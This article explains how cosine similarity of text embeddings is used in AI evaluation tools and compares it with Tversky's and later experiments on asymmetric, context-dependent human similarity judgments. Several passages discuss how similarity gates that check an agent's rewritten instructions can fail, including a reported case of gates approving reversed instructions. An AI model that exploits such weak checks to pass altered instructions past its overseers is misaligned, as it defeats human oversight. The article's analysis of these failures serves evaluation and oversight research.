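# Symmetric embedding similarity and human judgments of similarity in AI evaluation

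## How similarity scores are used to check that meaning is kept

Embedding similarity estimates how close two texts are in meaning. A trained model turns each text into a list of numbers, and a short formula compares the two lists to produce one score. When nobody has time to read every text, developers of AI systems use such scores for tasks such as marking a chatbot's answers against answers that people wrote, or checking that an instruction still means the same thing after a model has rewritten it. The score then replaces a person's judgment of whether the two texts mean the same thing. Since the 1970s, however, psychologists have reported that people's judgments of similarity depend on the direction of the comparison (a may seem more like b than b seems like a) and on its context, while the usual score depends on neither. If that difference matters, automatic checks may give wrong results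 about whether AI outputs keep the intended meaning, and may mislead the people who use them to oversee AI systems.

### Turning a text into numbers

The list of numbers is the text's embedding. Such a list is called a vector and can be pictured as an arrow from the origin to a point in space. The space has one dimension for each number in the list. In OpenAI's developer guide, *Vector embeddings*, the default is 1,536 dimensions for the smaller of the two main models and 3,072 for the larger. A short question and a full page get lists of the same length from the same model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the usual construction in *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*. A language model produces one vector for each word or piece of a word, taking the surrounding words into account, and a pooling step then merges these into a single vector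 for the whole text.

Older metrics counted shared words or characters, which can favour a sentence with the wrong meaning. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (Makaiová, Fajčík and Jarolím, 2025) gives the example of a reference sentence, "The cat sat on a mat". Such a metric will typically rate "The mat sat on a cat" above "My cat sat on a rug", although the sentence about the rug is closer to the reference in meaning. Embeddings are supposed to correct this by placing texts with related content near each other, even when they share few words.

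Models acquire this ability mostly through contrastive training. The trainer supplies pairs of texts that belong together, along with texts that do not belong with them, and adjusts the model so that the embeddings of a pair move closer and the others move away. Zhang and colleagues give the standard loss, the quantity that training pushes down. For a text x with a partner y⁺ and a number of unrelated texts y⁻, it is

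loss = −log [ e^(s(x, y⁺)/τ) / ( e^(s(x, y⁺)/τ) + Σ e^(s(x, y⁻)/τ) ) ]

where s is the similarity of two embeddings and τ, the temperature, is a setting that controls how much small differences in similarity count. Suppose τ is 0.1 and there is just one unrelated text. If the partner scores 0.9 and the unrelated text 0.8, the loss is about 0.31. If the unrelated text drops to 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.0003, and the model has little left to learn from that example.

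Similarity scores therefore depend heavily on which pairs the trainer supplies. *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy* (2025) lists typical sources for several widely used models: the title and body of a web page, the title and abstract of a scientific paper, and a question and its answer on a forum. A question does not mean the same as its answer, so training on such pairs draws together texts about the same thing, whether or not they mean the same. OpenAI describes the distance between two embeddings as a measure of "relatedness". The mixture varies, though, and Zhang and colleagues also list paraphrases and human similarity ratings among the training data.

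### Cosine similarity

The commonest way to compare two embeddings is to take the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The dot product a · b multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The length ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries.

*Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) compares "The weather is cold today" with "It is freezing today" and with "A dog is sleeping on the sofa". The arithmetic can be shown with a toy model that assigns these sentences the two-dimensional vectors (3, 4), (4, 3) and (4, −3). For the two weather sentences, the dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. For the first weather sentence and the dog sentence, the dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0, so the cosine is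 0 and the vectors are at a right angle.

A vector's length does not affect its cosine similarity. Replacing (3, 4) with (6, 8) doubles the length but keeps the direction, so the cosine with (4, 3) is still 0.96 (48/50). The measure is older than neural embeddings. *From Frequency to Meaning* (2010) called it the most popular way to compare vectors built by counting words. The score can range from −1 to 1, but *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025), a work on automatic grading, says that pairs of text embeddings score between 0 and 1 in practice.

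The score is symmetric, meaning that swapping the two texts doesn't change it, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter (3 × 4 equals 4 × 3). It is also context-free, because the formula uses only the two embeddings and ignores everything else, such as the reason for the comparison or the other texts under consideration.

### What developers use the scores for

The simplest use is grading, where software compares an AI system's answer with a reference answer written by a person. Ragas' *Semantic Similarity*, part of the documentation of an evaluation toolkit, describes the steps: embed both answers with the same model, take the cosine of the two embeddings, and report it as the score. In its example, the reference gives the Eiffel Tower's location and height, the answer gives only the location, and the score is 0.8151. The score would be the same if the two texts were swapped, so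 that the answer added a height missing from the reference.

LlamaIndex, a framework for building applications on language models, includes a grader that by default passes an answer with a similarity score of at least 0.8. LlamaIndex's *Embedding Similarity Evaluator* warns that a high score does not imply a correct answer, and a comment on the page notes that supplying the question does not affect the result. *Similarity (embeddings)* documents the same kind of check in Promptfoo, a testing tool. OpenAI directed its customers to Promptfoo when it scheduled its own evaluation service to close on 30 November 2026. Researchers also use cosine similarity to produce the labels against which they test other methods. In *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026), an answer counts as correct if its cosine similarity with a reference reaches a chosen value, so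 a fault in the score would carry over into the labels.

An AI agent working through a long task may rephrase its instructions, and its operators want to know that the new version still means the same thing. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) describes a "drift guard" in a working agent system. The guard computes drift as 1 minus the cosine between the original instruction and the rewrite, and it should raise an alarm when drift exceeds 0.4, which corresponds to a cosine below 0.60. Its purpose is to confirm meaning preservation, which requires the rewrite (the output) to keep the meaning of the original instruction (the source) to the degree its use requires. *SPARTA* (2025) applies a similar filter in research on image models, where a reworded query passes as a paraphrase only if its cosine with the original exceeds 0.825.

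NVIDIA documents a procedure for removing duplicates from a collection that embeds every document, sorts the embeddings into clusters, computes the cosine of each pair within a cluster, and keeps one document from every group of near-copies. A wrong match deletes a document with distinct content. Semantic caches also compare embeddings. Tacheny (2026) explains in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* that such a cache saves its answers and returns one of them again if somebody later asks a sufficiently similar question, so a wrong match gives the user the answer to a different question.

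Similarity scores can be used to group a language model's sampled answers by meaning. If a model answers the same question many times with some randomness switched on and the answers agree in content, it is probably confident, even if the wording varies. If the content varies, the model may be guessing. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) groups answers greedily. The first answer starts a group, every other answer whose cosine with it reaches the threshold joins, and the first answer left over starts the next group. The result can depend on which answer comes first, since a may be close to b and b to c without a being close to c. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) groups answers at a cosine above 0.75, adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and computes the semantic entropy, −Σ P log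 P, over the groups. A single group gives an entropy of 0, and two equally likely groups give about 0.69. If the grouping step wrongly puts "yes" and "no" together, the entropy will be too low and the model will look more certain than it is.

*Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?* (hamel.dev, 2025) advises against generic similarity metrics in most applications. It recommends that developers instead write pass-or-fail tests for the errors they find in their own system.

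### Thresholds and AUROC

In most of these uses, software accepts a text if its similarity score meets a fixed threshold and rejects it otherwise. A check of this form is a similarity gate. Raising the threshold lets fewer bad texts through but also rejects more good ones.

Some developers keep the tool's default threshold. *SPARTA* chose its threshold more carefully, testing values from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 on an annotated set of examples. The researchers compared the thresholds by F1, which balances the share of accepted texts that are paraphrases against the share of paraphrases that the filter accepts. After trying finer steps around the best value, they settled on 0.825, which admitted fewer false paraphrases.

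A threshold chosen this way is specific to one embedding model. Tacheny explains that a trained model's vectors are concentrated in a narrow region of the space, so even unrelated texts can have a high cosine similarity, and how high depends on the model. A threshold of 0.8 may be strict for one model and lax for another, even if both rank the same pairs in nearly the same order.

Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a score orders cases, independent of any threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. For example, suppose two faithful rewrites (the positives) score 0.95 and 0.85, and two rewrites that changed the meaning (the negatives) score 0.90 and 0.60. The faithful rewrite scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ordering gives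 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means the ordering is almost completely reversed. A good AUROC does not guarantee a good gate, because the threshold may be badly set. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 would accept all four of these rewrites.

### The argument from human similarity

In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recall the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1977 argument that human similarity judgments violate the axioms of a metric, the rules that any measure of distance obeys. One of those rules is that the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a. Ku and colleagues consider this literature directly relevant to AI systems, which represent information as vectors. The argument can also be applied to automatic checks on AI outputs.

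1. The metrics are symmetric and context-free.
2. Human similarity judgments are neither.
3. Judging that an output preserves the meaning of its source is a similarity judgment of that kind.
4. The metrics therefore make systematic errors about meaning preservation.
5. Those errors matter for the oversight of AI systems.

Each premise can fail separately. The cosine formula is symmetric, but other metrics are also in use. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) describes scores that treat one text as a query and the other as a candidate, and that give different results when the texts are swapped. Premise 2 needs to be tested by experiment. Tversky explained the effects of direction with his contrast model, which weighs shared features against distinctive ones. People might show these effects when they compare two countries but not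 when they compare two versions of a sentence.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is a claim about what kind of judgment people make. Someone who checks a rewritten instruction may be judging whether it is equivalent to the original, not how alike the two are. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) lists the use of similarity as a proxy for equivalence as a limitation of grouping by embeddings. Two texts are usually treated as equivalent when each entails the other, that is, when each must be true if the other is. This relation is symmetric, so a symmetric score would have the right form for it, however people rate likeness. A symmetric score does have the wrong form when only one direction of entailment matters, as with a summary that may leave things out but must not add any, but this follows from the logic of entailment rather than from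 how people judge likeness.

The "therefore" in premise 4 also needs another step. If people find an output slightly more like its source than the source is like the output, but both ratings fall on the same side of the threshold between "kept" and "lost", a symmetric score need not cause any wrong decisions. For the errors to be systematic, the asymmetry must be large enough to change verdicts and must change them in a predictable direction. As for premise 5, even systematic errors would do little harm to oversight if overseers seldom relied on these scores, or if other checks caught the errors that the gates let through.

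The metrics may also fail badly for a reason other than the one premise 4 gives. Opitz and colleagues point out that a high score may reflect similarity, relatedness, paraphrase or relevance, which are distinct concepts, or may come mostly from the words the texts share. Training on question-answer pairs could by itself make texts on the same subject score high, whatever they assert about it. Frias reports that deployed gates approved reversed instructions and attributes this to shared wording. Changing one word can often reverse an order, while a faithful restatement may replace nearly every word. Neither explanation involves direction or context. A score that distinguishes source from output should help if symmetry is the fault, but if the fault is shared wording, a directional score using the same embeddings could fail on the same texts.

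## Asymmetry in human similarity judgments

Most of the evidence that people's similarity judgments depend on direction goes back to Tversky's *Features of Similarity* (1977). Psychologists at the time usually modelled similarity geometrically, representing each object as a point in a space and taking a greater distance between two points to mean that people would find the objects less similar. Comparing texts by their embeddings follows the same idea, so Tversky's objections to geometric models are also relevant to embeddings.

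### The metric axioms

A distance d is a metric if it satisfies three axioms for any objects a, b and c:

- Minimality: d(a, b) ≥ d(a, a) = 0
- Symmetry: d(a, b) = d(b, a)
- Triangle inequality: d(a, b) + d(b, c) ≥ d(a, c)

Minimality implies that every object is equally similar to itself. Tversky pointed out that people call some pairs of identical items "same" more reliably than other pairs. In recognition experiments, people mistake some items for another item more often than they identify them correctly. If the frequency of these responses measures similarity, such an item is more similar to something else than to itself.

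The triangle inequality implies that if a is close to b and b is close to c, then a and c cannot be very far apart. Tversky's counterexample, based on one by William James, compares countries in the 1970s. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Tversky did not regard this as a refutation, because the axiom is about sums of distances and ratings that only rank pairs cannot easily contradict it.

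He rejected symmetry more firmly, calling it "apparently false". In "a is like b", a is the subject and b is the referent, and people do not choose them at random. They say that the son resembles the father and that an ellipse is like a circle, but seldom the reverse. Sometimes both directions make sense but differ in meaning. "A man is like a tree" suggests that people have roots, and "a tree is like a man" suggests that trees have a life history.

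Cosine similarity is symmetric, and it makes every text equally similar to itself, with a cosine of 1. It does not guarantee the triangle inequality. For example, if distance is defined as 1 minus the cosine, three vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees have a distance of about 0.29 between neighbors but 1 between the first and last. Tversky's objection about symmetry is therefore the one of his three that applies most directly to the scores developers use.

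### The contrast model

Tversky represented each object as a set of features instead of a point in space. A feature can be a visible part, a concrete property such as size, or an abstract one such as complexity. People know far more about a country or a person than they can use in one comparison, so he assumed that they select a short list of relevant features for each task. If objects a and b have feature sets A and B, the comparison depends on the features they share (A∩B), the features that only a has (A−B), and the features that only b has (B−A).

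Similarity should rise when objects gain shared features and fall when they gain distinctive ones. Tversky illustrated this with block letters, treating each straight line as a feature. E is more similar to F than to I, because it shares more lines with F. I is more similar to F than to E, because I and F differ by fewer lines. He added an independence assumption: if changing two of the three components raises similarity, it must do so whatever the third component is. With two more technical assumptions, he proved that similarity can take the form

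S(a, b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A)

In Tversky's contrast model, the function f measures salience, which he linked to intensity, frequency, familiarity, good form and the amount of information an object carries. The weights θ, α and β are zero or positive and may change with the task.

He also described a ratio model, which keeps the score between 0 and 1:

S(a, b) = f(A∩B) / [f(A∩B) + αf(A−B) + βf(B−A)]

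If α and β are both 1, the similarity is the salience of the shared features divided by the salience of all the features that either object has. If α is 1 and β is 0, it is the share of a's features that b also has, which usually changes when a and b are swapped.

To see when the contrast model gives asymmetric results, subtract one direction from the other. The shared features cancel, leaving

S(a, b) − S(b, a) = (α − β) × [f(B−A) − f(A−B)]

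The difference is zero if α equals β or if the two sets of distinctive features are equally salient. When the salience of a set is the sum of its members' saliences, the second condition means that a and b are equally salient overall, so asymmetry requires both unequal weights and unequally salient objects.

Suppose that a and b share 6 features, a has 2 of its own, b has 8 of its own, and every feature has a salience of 1. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2,

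S(a, b) = 6 − (0.8 × 2) − (0.2 × 8) = 2.8

S(b, a) = 6 − (0.8 × 8) − (0.2 × 2) = −0.8

The negative value has no special meaning because the scale has no natural zero. With the same features and weights, the ratio model gives 0.65 for the similarity of a to b and 0.47 for the similarity of b to a. In both models, a is more similar to b than b is to a.

Tversky's focusing hypothesis is that people concentrate on the subject of a comparison, so α should exceed β. A less salient object should then seem more similar to a more salient one than the other way round. *Studies of Similarity* (Tversky and Gati, 1978) gives the example of a toy train, which is quite similar to a real train because the real train has most of the toy's features. A real train is less similar to a toy train because it has many features that the toy lacks. If people are asked how similar two things are "to each other", neither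 is the subject, so α should equal β and the asymmetry should disappear.

The weights in the worked example are invented, and the gap depends heavily on them. With α = 0.55 and β = 0.45, the same features give a gap of 0.6 instead of 3.6. The model allows an asymmetry of almost any size, including none, so its size has to be measured by experiment.

### Tversky's experiments

Tversky's participants were Israeli college students. The best-known experiment used 21 pairs of countries in which one country was more prominent, such as the United States and Mexico. One group of 69 students confirmed which country in each pair was more prominent. Another 69 chose the phrase they preferred for each pair, and 66 of them preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. In all 21 pairs, most people put the more prominent country second. Tversky and Gati report majorities ranging from 66%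 for the United States and the USSR, where prominence was presumably hard to settle, to 99% for Poland and the USSR.

A preference between two phrases might only show which one sounds more natural. Tversky therefore had two groups of 77 students rate the similarity of the same pairs of countries on a 20-point scale. The groups saw each pair in opposite orders, and the prominent country came first in about half of the pairs on each list. Ratings were higher when the prominent country was the referent (t = 2.99, p < 0.01, 154 people). Tversky and Gati report a mean difference of 0.42 points.

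The gap is about 0.24 standard deviations, calculated by dividing the t value by the square root of the number of people. Psychologists conventionally call this a small effect. The figure is rough because each student rated each pair in only one direction, so the spread of the scores also reflects differences between pairs.

When two groups of 23 rated how different the countries were, the asymmetry reversed, as the model predicts. They rated the prominent country as more different from the other than the other was from it, by an average of 0.63 points (about 0.33 standard deviations). The asymmetry in similarity also appeared with geometric figures. In half of the 16 pairs, one figure had a more regular form, and in the other half, one was more complex. Two groups of 66 gave higher similarity ratings when the regular or complex figure was the referent than when it was the subject, by an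 average of 0.56 points (about a quarter of a standard deviation).

Another experiment measured errors instead of ratings. Tversky and Yoav Cohen flashed pairs of block letters on a noisy screen, each for about a thousandth of a second, and 32 people pressed a key to indicate whether the two were identical. Within each block of ten trials, one letter was a fixed standard that people knew in advance, and Tversky treated it as the referent. He counted a letter as more prominent if it contained all the lines of the other, as E contains F. People wrongly answered "same" in 17.1% of trials when the standard contained the other letter, but in 12.4% when the other letter contained the standard. This effect is larger, at about 0.78 standard deviations, and sentence wording can't explain it because the task involved no sentences.

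Tversky also reanalysed older data. In 1957 Ernst Rothkopf had asked 598 people whether pairs of Morse code signals were the same. Of 555 comparisons between signals of different length, 336 drew more "same" answers when the shorter signal came first, 181 drew more when the longer came first, and 38 were tied. The average gap was 3.3 percentage points, rising to 4.7 where one signal was contained in the other. In a 1967 experiment by Myron Wish that used tones, the gap was 5.9 points. These data support the model less directly, because neither experiment had a fixed standard. Tversky inferred from the direction of the asymmetry that the first signal was the subject, so that direction could not also test the prediction.

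Eleanor Rosch had already reported related results for colours, line orientations and numbers. People preferred "103 is virtually 100" to "100 is virtually 103". She also fixed one item at the centre of a semicircular board and asked people to place another at a distance that felt right. They placed the items closer together when the fixed one was a prototype, such as pure red or a round number. Rosch attributed such results to the special role of prototypes and Tversky to salience, but the two explanations mostly predict the same asymmetries.

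Tversky wrote that symmetry "seems to hold in many contexts" and is a useful approximation in many others. Tversky and Gati called violations of symmetry "relatively small" and recommended keeping geometric models as first approximations. They had also found that similarity ratings change with the other objects under consideration. They explained this by diagnosticity, which is how useful a feature is for sorting those objects into groups.

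### Later experiments on ratings

Two decades later, Aguilar and Medin (1999) tried to extend the findings in *Asymmetries of comparison* but could not reproduce the main one. In their first experiment, 84 students at Northwestern University rated the similarity of 12 pairs of countries and 12 pairs of animals on a 9-point scale. Separate volunteers had judged which country was larger or more populous, and which animal was bigger or more ferocious. The mean rating for animals was 4.88 in both directions. The mean for countries was 5.48 with the more prominent country as referent and 5.39 with the order reversed, a difference well within chance. Mixing in pairs from other domains or asking about similarity "with respect to size" made no difference.

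The sample was small, since an experiment needs roughly 140 people to detect an effect of 0.24 standard deviations four times out of five. But the second experiment, with 261 participants, also failed to reproduce Tversky's result. Participants rated the similarity or difference of 30 word pairs, such as "surgeon" and "butcher", and some also listed the features they had in mind. Average similarity was negligibly higher when the prominent item was the subject, the opposite of what Tversky found. Results for individual pairs were inconsistent. People who also listed features rated a kangaroo's similarity to a rabbit at 5.97 and a rabbit's similarity to a kangaroo at 4.87, against the prediction, while people who only gave ratings showed a slight difference in the predicted direction (4.39 and 4.76).

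This experiment also undermined the idea of prominence. Tversky had found almost perfect agreement between the item people called more prominent and the item they preferred as a referent. Aguilar and Medin asked the same two questions and found only a weak relation that could be due to chance. Three measures of prominence together accounted for no more than 4% of the variation between pairs in the asymmetry of their similarity ratings. People did seem to focus on the subject, as Tversky supposed, since they listed more distinctive features for it than for the referent (an average of 57 against 51 in similarity judgments), but this focus did not show up in their ratings.

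Aguilar and Medin found an asymmetry only in their third experiment. They selected 12 pairs on which the measures of prominence agreed and asked each person to rate both directions, one immediately after the other. The average rating was 4.22 when the more prominent item was the referent and 3.97 when it was the subject. Nine of the 12 pairs differed as predicted, a proportion close to the 15 of 21 in Tversky's country ratings. Asking the two questions in succession made the change of direction obvious, so some people may have thought their answers should differ.

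A 1996 experiment by Richard Catrambone and colleagues found a small asymmetry with familiar and unfamiliar countries, even though each person saw only one direction of comparison. Aguilar and Medin repeated it with the same materials and procedure. The averages differed in the predicted direction, but by less than a tenth of a rating point, and the difference was not reliable even when they pooled data from twice as many people as Catrambone had tested. They had no explanation for the failure. Other researchers have reported asymmetric similarity ratings for melodies and for comparisons between oneself and other people.

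Dividing each rating gap by the length of its scale (19 steps from 1 to 20, or 8 from 1 to 9) makes the gaps comparable in size. A positive gap is in the direction Tversky predicted.

| Experiment | Material and task | Gap in points | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Gati | 21 country pairs, similarity | 0.42 | 2.2% |
| Tversky and Gati | 21 country pairs, difference | 0.63 | 3.3% |
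| Tversky and Gati | 16 pairs of figures, similarity | 0.56 | 2.9% |
| Aguilar and Medin, first | 12 country pairs, similarity | 0.09 (not reliable) | 1.1% |
| Aguilar and Medin, second | 30 word pairs, similarity, ratings only | −0.06 (not reliable) | −0.8% |
| Aguilar and Medin, third | 12 selected pairs, both directions rated | 0.25 | 3.1% |

Even the reliable gaps average about 2 to 3% of the scale. If that scale corresponded evenly to scores from 0 to 1, a gap of this size would change the result of a similarity gate with a threshold of 0.80 only for texts scoring within about 0.03 of the threshold. A particular pair could show a larger gap, but the kangaroo and rabbit example shows how hard it is to tell a large asymmetry in one pair from noise.

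### Is the asymmetry in the sentence?

In *Similar, and Similar Concepts* (1996), Lila Gleitman, a psychologist of language, and her colleagues accepted that people respond differently to the two sentences about Korea and China, but denied that similarity itself is asymmetric. In five experiments, they reproduced the asymmetry for 20 English expressions that seem plainly symmetric, including "equal" and "identical". If a equals b, then b equals a, so an asymmetry in people's responses cannot show that the relation is asymmetric. Gleitman and her colleagues traced the asymmetry in responses to the positions of the nouns. One noun is the subject and the other is in the complement (the position after "similar to"), and readers treat the complement as a landmark for locating the subject.

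Swapping the nouns in a spatial sentence can make it sound odd without changing whether it is true. "The bicycle is next to the building" sounds ordinary, but "the building is next to the bicycle" sounds odd. In *Symmetry and Symmetrical Predicates*, Gleitman and Partee (2020) recount how experimenters asked people when they would say that a garage is next to a bicycle. One person imagined a big statue of a bicycle with a little garage on wheels circling it. Another imagined parking a bicycle and coming back to find a garage built beside it. Both invented a scene in which the bicycle could serve as the landmark.

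The team then used nonsense words, so that the objects had no salience of their own. People read sentences such as "The zup is similar to the rif" and decided which of the two was more important, more famous, older, bigger or less mobile. On a scale from −1 (the zup) to +1 (the rif), the averages were 0.45 for importance, 0.41 for age, 0.38 for fame and for size, and 0.15 for immobility, all reliably above zero. Because the words had no meaning, only their positions in the sentence could have produced the answers. Gleitman and Partee conclude that the asymmetry in Tversky's findings was an "illusion" that came from putting a symmetric word into an asymmetric sentence.

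Tversky had also tied asymmetry to the form of the question, and both accounts predict that it should disappear when the nouns are joined by "and". *Real-time processing of symmetrical predicates*, a more recent eye-tracking project, cites "North Korea and China are similar" as a sentence that restores the symmetry. The accounts differ on the cause. For Tversky, people who rate the similarity of China to Korea give more weight to China's distinctive features, so they find less similarity than in the reverse order. On the linguistic account, they find the same similarity in both orders but respond to an odd choice of landmark. The results with nonsense words show that sentence position alone can make something seem important, but not that it explains the whole gap in the ratings. Position also cannot explain the mistakes with letters and Morse signals, which involved no sentences.

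The difference matters for checking AI outputs because human raters usually answer a question in words. "Is the rewrite similar to the original?" makes the rewrite the subject and the original the reference point, whereas "Do these two texts mean the same?" gives both texts the same role. If the linguistic account is right, a developer could remove much of the asymmetry from human ratings by changing the question, and a symmetric score would then be closer to those ratings.

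### Replies from geometric theorists

Tversky's results count against a pure distance as a model of similarity ratings. They leave open a distance combined with something else. In 1978 Carol Krumhansl proposed that perceived dissimilarity depends both on the distance between two objects and on how crowded the space is around each. In her distance-density model,

D(a, b) = d(a, b) + uρ(a) + vρ(b)

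where d is an ordinary symmetric distance, ρ is the density of other objects around a point, and u and v are weights. Suppose the distance is 3, the density is 1 around a and 4 around b, and the weights are 0.5 and 0.2. Then D(a, b) is 4.3 and D(b, a) is 5.2, so a seems closer to b than b does to a, even though the underlying distance is symmetric. Later tests gave density only partial support as a cause.

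Robert Nosofsky made a more general case in 1991. As Johannesson (1997), in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, recounts, he reviewed a formula that Eric Holman had proposed in 1979:

p(a, b) = F[s(a, b) + r(a) + c(b)]

Here p is the observed similarity of a to b, s is a symmetric similarity, and F is any increasing function. The terms r(a) and c(b) are biases of the individual objects, where r applies to the object that comes first and c to the one that comes second. Nosofsky called this stimulus bias. It might reflect how often people encounter the object, how typical it is of its category, or how regular its form is.

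Tversky's own model fits this formula when the salience of a set is the sum of its features' saliences. The contrast model then becomes

S(a, b) = (θ + α + β)f(A∩B) − αf(A) − βf(B)

The first term is symmetric, and each of the others depends on only one object. In the worked example, f(A) is 8 and f(B) is 14, so S(a, b) = 12 − 6.4 − 2.8 = 2.8, as before, and S(b, a) = 12 − 11.2 − 1.6 = −0.8. Any asymmetry in this version of the contrast model comes from the salience of the individual objects, not from a direction in the relation between them.

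Under the bias formula, the object with the larger value of c − r is always the better referent, so preferred directions cannot form a cycle. If a is more similar to b than b is to a, and b is more similar to c than c is to b, then a must be more similar to c than c is to a. Experiments can test this prediction. Tversky's main finding, that the more prominent object is the better referent, is consistent with it. Nosofsky identified cases that stimulus bias could not explain, so the formula does not cover every asymmetry.

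Johannesson simplified the model to one number per object, its prominence. The model multiplies a symmetric similarity by the referent's prominence divided by the subject's. Six people rated all 72 ordered pairs of nine countries. The model's average error in fitting their ratings was 0.043, against 0.154 for a model that gave both directions their average. The gap was even wider for eight people who rated colours. These groups are very small, and each person rated each ordered pair only once, so part of the asymmetry the model fitted may have been ordinary inconsistency. When Johannesson fitted the country models to incomplete data, the asymmetric ones matched or beat the symmetric one only when about 15 or fewer of the 72 ratings were missing.

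The geometric replies to Tversky weaken the argument that asymmetric ratings show embeddings to be the wrong kind of representation. A developer who wanted scores to imitate such ratings could keep the cosine and add a number for each text, perhaps based on its length or familiarity. The usual cosine score has no such term, so Tversky's criticism still applies to it wherever human ratings show the asymmetries he described.

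### Stories and rewritten texts

Studies of asymmetry in texts longer than a word or phrase have mostly tested which direction of comparison people prefer. In *Informativity and Asymmetry in Comparisons* (Bowdle and Gentner, 1997), 48 students compared pairs of one-paragraph stories. In one story, a young monk named Peter spills his food, is dismayed because he regards waste as a sin, and fasts for a week. In one variant, a monk named Luke also spills his food and fasts, but the reason is missing. Other variants either gave a reason that did not fit the plot or shuffled the events.

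The students preferred comparisons with the less coherent story as the subject and the more coherent one as the referent. Bowdle and Gentner argue that people want a comparison to be informative and that new information passes from the referent to the subject. "Luke's story is like Peter's" leads the reader to infer why Luke fasted, whereas the reverse adds little. In a further experiment, coherence predicted the preferred direction better than the number of distinctive features did, which counts against Tversky's explanation. Bowdle and Gentner's account does not require similarity itself to be asymmetric, since people could find the stories equally similar in both directions and still find one direction more informative.

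Mo and Gentner (2024), in *Exploring Analogical Asymmetry*, repeated the test with stories that had parallel plots but different characters and settings. On a 6-point scale, 91 students rated which direction of comparison was more informative. The average rating was 3.85, slightly but reliably above the midpoint of 3.5, in favour of using the coherent story as the referent. Before each rating, the students listed what the two stories had in common. At least once, 89% of them included a causal link that only one story contained, filling in the missing reason without noticing. If overseers do the same with a rewritten instruction, they may miss that it has lost a reason or a condition, and their judgment would then be a poor standard for any metric.

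The evidence for asymmetric ratings comes from experiments on countries, figures, word pairs and other short items, many of which differ greatly in prominence. None of these experiments had people rate the similarity of a sentence and its rewrite in both directions. The contrast model predicts little asymmetry between a source and a faithful output, because they share most of their content and have few distinctive features to weight.

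Tversky's contrast model predicts more asymmetry when one text leaves out something the other includes. In the Ragas example, the answer omits the Eiffel Tower's height, one of the two facts in the reference. If each fact counts as one feature, the weights from the worked example give a similarity of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the answer to the reference, but 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for the reference to the answer. Real readers' ratings probably wouldn't differ that much, since the gaps for countries and figures were small.

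## How context changes human similarity judgments

Whether human similarity judgments depend on context is a separate question from whether they depend on direction. Context can mean the other items in view, the respect in which a person compares two things (such as the taste or colour of two fruits), or the task, since judging similarity may differ from judging difference. The evidence is by far the strongest for naming a respect, which can move a rating from one end of the scale to the other. The evidence about other items in view is weaker than its fame suggests, because the best-known experiments had a design flaw.

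### Other items in view

Tversky attributed a feature's salience to its intensity and its diagnosticity. Intensity, such as the loudness of a tone or the clarity of a picture, stays much the same whatever else is present. Diagnosticity is the feature's usefulness for sorting the objects under consideration. For example, being real doesn't help people sort a set of actual animals, because all of them are real, but it does once the set also includes a centaur and a mermaid. Tversky predicted that a feature gains weight when people can use it for sorting, which makes objects that share it seem more alike. Adding or removing one object could therefore change how similar two others seem.

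To test this, he asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. Sweden and Hungary were always among the options. The third option was Poland for one group of 35 students and Norway for another.

| Country chosen as most similar to Austria | With Poland as third option | With Norway as third option |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 49% | 14% |
| Hungary | 36% | 60% |
| The third option | 15% | 26% |

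Other students had sorted each set of four countries into pairs. With Poland in the set, 60% paired Austria with Sweden, which left the two communist countries together. With Norway in the set, 96% paired Austria with Hungary, which left the two Scandinavian countries together. The similarity choices shifted in the same direction as the sorting, as Tversky had predicted.

Austria was an unusually strong case. Across 20 such sets of countries, the average shift was 9 percentage points. Drawings of faces produced larger shifts. Asked which of three faces was most similar to a neutral one, 44% of people chose a frowning face when the other two were smiling, but only 12% chose it when one of the other two was also frowning.

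These shifts do not prove that anyone saw Austria and Sweden differently. *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle* (Evers and Lakens, 2014) describes an alternative explanation, substitution, which Douglas Medin and two colleagues raised in 1995. The term is an analogy with a shop where chocolate ice cream takes customers away from vanilla.

1. Suppose half of the people think Austria is most like the Scandinavian countries and half think it is most like the communist ones. Nobody ever changes their mind.
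2. When the third option is Poland, the first half all choose Sweden, which gets 50%. The other half divide evenly between Hungary and Poland, which get 25% each.
3. When the third option is Norway, the first half divide between Sweden and Norway, at 25% each, and the other half all choose Hungary.
4. Sweden's share has dropped from 50% to 25% and Hungary's has doubled, although every person's view of every pair of countries is the same as before.

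This could explain much of the shift in Tversky's figures. If everyone who chose Norway would otherwise have chosen Sweden, and everyone who chose Poland would otherwise have chosen Hungary, support for the Scandinavian side fell from 49% to 40%, a drop of 9 points rather than 35.

Rankings avoid the problem of substitution because, if people put all three options in order, a researcher can ignore the third and count how many placed Sweden above Hungary. Adding Norway can push Sweden out of first place, but Sweden will fall below Hungary only if people's opinion of those two countries changes. Tversky had tried rankings and reported the same pattern, but he had counted only the country that each person ranked first, so substitution could still have produced the pattern.

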